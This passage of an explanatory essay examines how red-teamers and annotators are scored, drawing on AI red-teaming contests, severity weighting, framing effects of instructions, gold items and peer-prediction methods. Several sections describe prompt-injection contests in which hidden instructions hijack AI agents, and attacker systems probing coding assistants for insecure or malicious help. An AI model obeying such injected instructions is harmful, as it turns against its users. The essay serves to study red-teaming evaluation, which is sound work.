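| Ines | 8 | 3 | **6** | 4 |
| Raj | 15 | 4 | 3 | **9** |

Each is best by one measure. Tom would be useful for stress-testing a filter, and Raj for a first look at a new model. Ines has the fewest successes, but a developer who has already fixed the known problems should probably hire her first.

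Combining the measures into one score still requires the organiser to choose how much a severe success is worth, because the results don't determine that. Suppose an ordinary success earns one point and a severe one earns *w* points. Tom then has 38 + 2*w* points and Wanda has 3 + 9*w*, so Tom wins if the organiser sets *w* at 4, they tie at 5, and Wanda wins at 6.

Someone also has to apply each measure. Novelty depends on what the developer already knows, so an attack that counts as new one month may not the next. Coverage depends on how finely the organiser divides up the kinds of harm. Reviewers often disagree even about whether an attack succeeded, and judging its severity requires finer distinctions.

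Severity ratings can also depend on who the reviewers are. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. A red-teamer who specialises in subtle stereotypes could therefore get low severity scores from reviewers outside the stereotyped groups.

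Some organisers already use more than one measure. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) describes an internal team that assessed the effectiveness, likelihood of success and novelty of techniques for altering prompts. The team assessed techniques, but a manager could also credit each one to the person who found it.

*Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) ranked participants in a contest to get unsafe pictures from image generators with innocent-looking prompts. Five validators checked each submission, which earned 0.2 points for each validator who thought the prompt safe and the picture unsafe. The organisers then multiplied each participant's total by a creativity score, based on how widely their prompts ranged over different meanings and kinds of failure. A participant with twice the creativity score of another could therefore reach the same final score with half as many points from validators.

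Under that rule, a prompt that openly asks for a violent picture earns nothing, however bad the result, because the contest was about failures that an innocent-looking request could cause. A good score is evidence of skill at finding those failures, and the person best at breaking a filter with openly malicious requests could come last.

### Paying for the shortest prompt

People adapt to what a contest rewards. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a contest with more than 500 participants and 40 challenges. Contestants hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read. A successful prompt earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it contained. The shortest successful prompt on each challenge also earned $200, which a rival could take by finding a shorter one.

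Nasr and colleagues wanted to encourage people to keep improving their attacks, and the rule does separate leaders who have solved everything. Gray Swan separated its five leaders by speed, which seems no closer to skill. But brevity has little to do with how much damage an attack does, and the penalty can outweigh a whole challenge. If points add up across challenges, the rule could produce this result:

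| Contestant | Challenges solved | Average prompt length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 39 | 100 tokens | 191,100 |
| Second | 40 | 250 tokens | 190,000 |

First prize was $8,000 and second prize $3,500, so the person who broke more systems would earn $4,500 less.

The contest also defined success more strictly than the paper. To score, a contestant had to make the agent carry out the hidden instruction and still finish the user's original task. When Nasr and colleagues measured how well the defences held up, they counted an attack as successful even if the agent didn't finish the original task. Someone who was very good at hijacking agents but usually disrupted their work would therefore do badly in the contest despite doing well by the paper's definition.

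### How instructions change the results

The instructions that red-teamers receive can also affect how often they succeed. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and some included no definition of what would count as harmful.

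They then tested the effect of such differences, using AI systems as the attackers. They took the instructions from five real exercises for people, including those of Ganguli and colleagues and Gray Swan, and had a language model rewrite them to name different risks. This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same AI attacker used each set to write 100 attacks, which it refined against each of five target models, and another model judged the replies. After failed runs, 20,812 results remained:

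| Feature of the instructions | Success rates |
|---|---|
| How precisely they name the risk | Broad 18.3%, medium 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | Without 14.4%, with 21.7% |
| Definitions of harm | Without 18.7%, with 15.1% |

Naming a specific risk raised the success rate for psychological harm from 20.7% with the broad version to 22.7%, but lowered it for physical harm from 14.6% to 12.5%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a dangerous act sets off the target's safeguards.

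The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than the number of attacks suggests. Within each exercise, either all versions of the instructions had examples or none did, so the comparison is between five exercises that differ in many other ways. The evidence on the risk and its precision is stronger, because the researchers varied both within each exercise. In their statistical model, a typical change in the type of risk multiplies the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplies them by 1.31. These changes would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

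Language models are notoriously sensitive to wording. If people respond similarly, two red-teamers who worked from different instructions cannot be ranked by their success rates. But people may be less sensitive to wording, or may respond in different ways. A person who reads an example of a successful attack, for instance, might copy it and stop looking for others.

Giving everyone the same instructions removes the unfair comparison, but the choice of instructions could still favour some people. An exercise about malware suits programmers, and one about self-harm may suit someone with clinical experience. Feffer and colleagues did not set out to test this, but they did repeat their experiment with a stronger AI attacker, which succeeded more often overall and showed the same main patterns. The results give no sign that the instructions changed which attacker did better, but comparing two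 AI systems of clearly different strength is a weak test.

### A tool and human experts who rewarded different attackers

Rankings can depend on who or what does the judging, even when the same rules apply to everyone. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which five university teams built AI systems to attack coding assistants built by five other teams. The results don't measure human skill because the attackers were programs, but contests between people use similar combinations of automated and human judging.

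Each attacker had 200 conversations with each assistant. A program first scanned the assistant's code for security flaws, and any flaw of at least medium seriousness made the attack a success. If it found none, three cybersecurity experts voted on whether the assistant had helped with a malicious request. Adding up the successes from the first tournament gives:

| Official place | Successes found by the tool | Successes found by the experts | Experts' successes as a share of the conversations left to them |
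|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 337 | 102 | 15% |
| 2 | 264 | 121 | 16% |
| 3 | 158 | 145 | 17% |
| 4 | 103 | 179 | 20% |
| 5 | 105 | 40 | 4% |

The experts' totals reverse the tool's ranking of the top four, which matches the official order. This is partly because the experts saw only the conversations in which the tool had found nothing, so an attacker that did well with the tool had fewer conversations for them to judge. Adjusting for this, as in the last column, makes the differences between the top four much smaller but leaves the order reversed.

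The rest of the difference makes sense because the tool and the experts defined success differently. The tool counted an attack as successful if the assistant wrote insecure code, which can happen in response to an innocent request, while the experts counted it if the assistant helped someone with bad intentions. In the third tournament, the winner had 529 successes by the tool's count and 31 by the experts', while the attacker with the most by the experts' count, 85, came fourth. A company might prefer the winner if it worries about its customers' software, or the fourth-place attacker if it worries about helping criminals.

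In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) show that the gap between the tool's ratings and the experts' ratings of their own attacker varied between assistants. In the second tournament, the tool counted 30% of the attacker's conversations with one assistant as successful, while the experts counted none. With another assistant, the figures were 12.5% and 10%.

The tool also took little account of severity. In the third tournament, the most common flaw was a resource leak, in which a program fails to release a file, connection or other resource it has finished using. The second most common was command injection, which can let an attacker run commands on the machine. Either flaw was enough for one success.

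To reward variety, Sahai and colleagues multiplied each attacker's success rate by a diversity score, which was higher when its successful conversations shared fewer word sequences. This changed the order only once in three tournaments, swapping fourth and fifth place in the second. The diversity score depends on wording, so an attacker can raise it by paraphrasing one idea. Sahai and colleagues considered paraphrasing useful because language models can respond differently to different wording, but the score would be a poor way to find someone like Ines.

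### Items with known answers and expert review

A score can't show whether the rule used to calculate it is right, so an evaluator needs other evidence. For annotators, the simplest kind is a set of hidden items with known answers. This assumes that the answers are correct, that annotators can't recognise the items, and that the items are like the rest of the work. The last assumption often fails because items whose answers everyone is sure of tend to be easy. Easy items will identify annotators who are guessing, but they won't distinguish good annotators from excellent ones.

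A small set also gives a rough result. Someone who gets 16 of 20 items right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 58% to 92%.

Even when the work is a matter of taste, an evaluator can make items with right answers by copying a response and adding a factual mistake to the copy. Anyone who reads carefully should prefer the original, whatever style they like. To test red-teamers in a similar way, an evaluator can plant weaknesses in a test system and count how many each person finds. This method assumes that planted weaknesses are as hard to find as natural ones, and a person who knows about the test may look for the kinds that are easy to plant.

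Experts can check ratings on items whose answers nobody knew in advance. The most efficient approach is to review the cases in which an annotator disagreed with the majority. If experts side with a low-rated annotator in 16 of 20 disputes, the annotator probably knows something that the pool doesn't. If they do so in only two, the low rating is probably deserved. Reviewing only disputes won't reveal mistakes that the annotator and the majority share, so the evaluator should add some undisputed cases too.

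Expert review assumes that the experts are right and have no stake in the outcome. They also shouldn't know the existing ranking. In the final of Amazon's competition, eight expert judges reviewed a random sample of attacks for qualities such as novelty, which is a good way to notice what a scoring formula misses. However, they received the leaderboard before they met to choose the winners. That is reasonable for awarding a prize, but it means their choice is not independent evidence that the leaderboard was right.

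Some evaluators judge raters by their record on earlier work. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) reuses 13,952 comparisons of arguments in which only one crowdworker judged each pair, so nobody could calculate agreement between workers. The dataset's creators had instead required workers to have an approval rate of at least 95% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Relying on that rate assumes that earlier clients checked the work and that it called for similar skills. An honest worker's rate could also be too low if a client had rejected work for disagreeing with the majority.

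### Predicting later performance

A useful rating should predict how well people do later. An evaluator could rate red-teamers in January and see whether the highest-rated people find the most new weaknesses in a different system in June. This test assumes that the later result is a good measure of quality. If the evaluator just counts successes both times, a correlation may show only that the count is reliable.

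Even a valid rating may predict later results weakly, because both measurements contain noise. If the errors in the two are independent,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the rating and the later result. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.5, the evaluator will see a correlation of about 0.47. A disappointing figure may therefore mean that people need more contests, and the evaluator should estimate both reliabilities before giving up on the rating. The check also has to include low-rated people, who are often no longer there to be measured.

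Prediction also depends on conditions staying similar, which is a strong assumption in red-teaming. Horal and colleagues' attacker came fourth, second and fifth in Amazon's three tournaments, according to the scores they report. They changed it between tournaments, but Sahai and colleagues saw large changes in other teams' places as well. Sahai and colleagues attribute these changes to defending teams training on the attacks that had beaten them, so the most successful attackers gave their opponents the most to learn from. Doing well in one tournament could therefore help to lower an attacker's score in the next. To test a rating fairly, an evaluator would need targets that hadn't learned from anyone's earlier attacks.

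### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a family of methods that score people by comparing their answers with those of others, without an answer key. Unlike a simple agreement score, it tries to make careful, honest answers the most rewarding ones. A version that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed in 2013 subtracts the agreement that two people would have even if they were looking at different items:

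$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree on the same item}) - P(\text{agree on different items})$$

Suppose annotators judge whether each answer is acceptable. A careful annotator is right 90% of the time, 80% of answers are acceptable, and half of all answers are long.

| Annotator | Compared with | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Another careful annotator | 82% | 62% | 0.20 |
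| Accepts everything | A careful annotator | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | A careful annotator | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Accepts only long answers | Someone who does the same | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

A simple agreement score would give 74% to the person who accepts everything, not far below the careful annotator's 82%. Peer prediction gives that person zero. But it assumes that people's answers agree mainly because of quality. When that assumption fails, as in the last row, two people who look only at length score more than twice as high as two people who read carefully. The method also doesn't help the pharmacist, whose answers are still compared with those of a crowd that is wrong.

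Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, can help someone who is right against the crowd. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns

$$\text{score} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{share who gave the answer}}{\text{typical predicted share}}\right)$$

where the typical prediction is a geometric mean. (People also earn points for accurate predictions.) Suppose 70% of a pool prefers the answer with the wrong dose and expects 90% of people to agree. The other 30% know that the mistake is common and expect 75% of people to make it. The correct answer is then more popular than people predicted, and earns 0.82. The wrong one is less popular than predicted, and earns −0.20.

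The method also treats raters who prefer detailed answers fairly. If everyone knows that the pool is split 70 to 30, both answers are exactly as popular as predicted, so both score zero.

The method rewards answers that are more common than annotators predicted, and these can include wrong answers. If 10% of a pool holds a false belief that the others think almost nobody holds, the believers will score well. The theory also assumes a large pool whose members start from the same background beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned. Annotators' work takes longer too, because they have to predict everyone else's answers as well as give their own.
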